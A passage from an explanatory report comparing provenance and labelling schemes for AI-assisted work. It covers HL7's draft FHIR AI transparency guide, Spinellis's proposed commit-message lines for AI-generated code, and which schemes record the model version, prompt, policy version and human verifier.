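These details are mainly for tracing errors after the event. Suppose a hospital discovers that an AI tool misread the units in scanned lab reports when using version 4 of its prompt. If the hospital stored the prompt version as well as the AI label on its 20,000 labelled records, it can recheck only the 600 that came from version 4, whereas with the label alone it may have to recheck all 20,000. At the ballot stage, HL7 advised that the fullest level of recording may not be worthwhile after a tool's early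 use. A hospital that followed this advice would have fewer details for tracing a fault in a later version.

HL7's own worked example is incomplete. It lists the person who verified the output, the AI system that wrote it, the lab result and patient summary used as inputs, and the prompt. It gives the AI's manufacturer but no version number, and it doesn't show whether the verifier changed anything or how closely they looked.

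A suggestion may also depend on several models. Malte Sussdorff, a German developer, described a system in which one AI transcribes a doctor's dictation and another turns the text into proposed records for the doctor to approve. The guide doesn't cover such chains, so his team saves the transcript separately with its own provenance record. A single "model version" line on the doctor's screen would leave out one of the models.

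The guide covers how computers exchange data and doesn't prescribe a screen. Sussdorff is building one that shows an "AI assisted" mark beside each field AI has touched, and clicking the mark opens the full details. Two practices with about ten doctors already use his system. Health Samurai gives no figures on whether the doctors open the details or make better decisions with them. John Moehrke, one of the guide's developers, said the guide's sole purpose is transparency and that it doesn't specify where AI is appropriate.

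HL7 has not yet approved the guide for publication. A draft went to a ballot in January 2026, and in August the developers were still working through the comments. They were aiming to publish it as a standard for trial use, and thought another ballot was possible. HL7 marks the latest draft as "not an authorized publication". Among the changes HL7 lists since the ballot version, the AI label is now compulsory and software can now record the AI's confidence.

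### Records attached to code changes

Programmers record changes to their code in systems such as Git, where each saved set of changes, called a commit, has a message explaining it. Spinellis's *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026), a proposal last revised in July 2026, would add standard lines to that message whenever AI helped with the code. These lines would name the tool and the model, summarise the task, list the prompts and state what the AI did, such as fixing a bug or suggesting a design. Including the AI's replies and reasoning would be optional.

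In his example, a programmer uses OpenAI's Codex with the model "gpt-5.5 medium" to improve a page layout. The programmer first prompts it to add a small space below the title, then a larger one. A reviewer who reads these prompts can see that only the spacing should change, and can question any other edits. The prompts are more useful than a version number because they differ from one commit to the next and show what the programmer wanted.

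Like the HL7 guide, the proposal is partly meant to help trace faults. A team that finds a bug months later can look for other code written with the same model. Spinellis also expects the lines to help reviewers decide where to look, because people and AI make different kinds of mistakes. This is plausible, but he doesn't report testing it.

The proposal has no line for a confidence score. It asks for the prompts the programmer typed, but not for the standing instructions that the tool's maker sends to the model with every request. If the maker changed those instructions, two commits could show the same tool, model and prompt even though the AI had worked under different instructions. Spinellis suggests that teams who find the lines too long can store them in notes attached to the commit. This keeps the visible message short, but reviewers have to look for the notes.

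### Which schemes have a place for the policy version

None of these schemes has a field specifically for the edition of the rules that a suggestion applied.

| Scheme | Model version | Prompt | Policy version | Confidence in this case | Person who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 source attributes | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act logs | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Only for remote biometric identification |
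| HL7 draft | Optional | Optional | A link, with no separate version | Optional | Optional |
| Spinellis's commit lines | Model name | Yes | No | No | No |

The HL7 draft comes closest, because FHIR's provenance record has an optional "policy" field for a link to the policy or plan behind an activity. Documentation from the software company Medplum gives patient consent and funding as examples. These are reasons an activity was allowed, whereas a moderation policy determines the right answer. The link in HL7's worked example also appears to point to a policy that authorises the use of AI. A platform could use the field to link to its harassment rules, but if the address always leads to the latest edition, then after a revision the record would point to rules the AI was not given.

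Another part of the example shows a better way to record a policy version. It lists the definition of a care plan, which sets out what care a patient should receive, among the things the AI used. FHIR allows such a definition to have its own version number, so a record can identify the version that the AI applied. Storing the policy this way would also distinguish a change in the rules from a change in the rest of the prompt. Pinterest already separates the two in its labelling records, as Dobi and colleagues describe.
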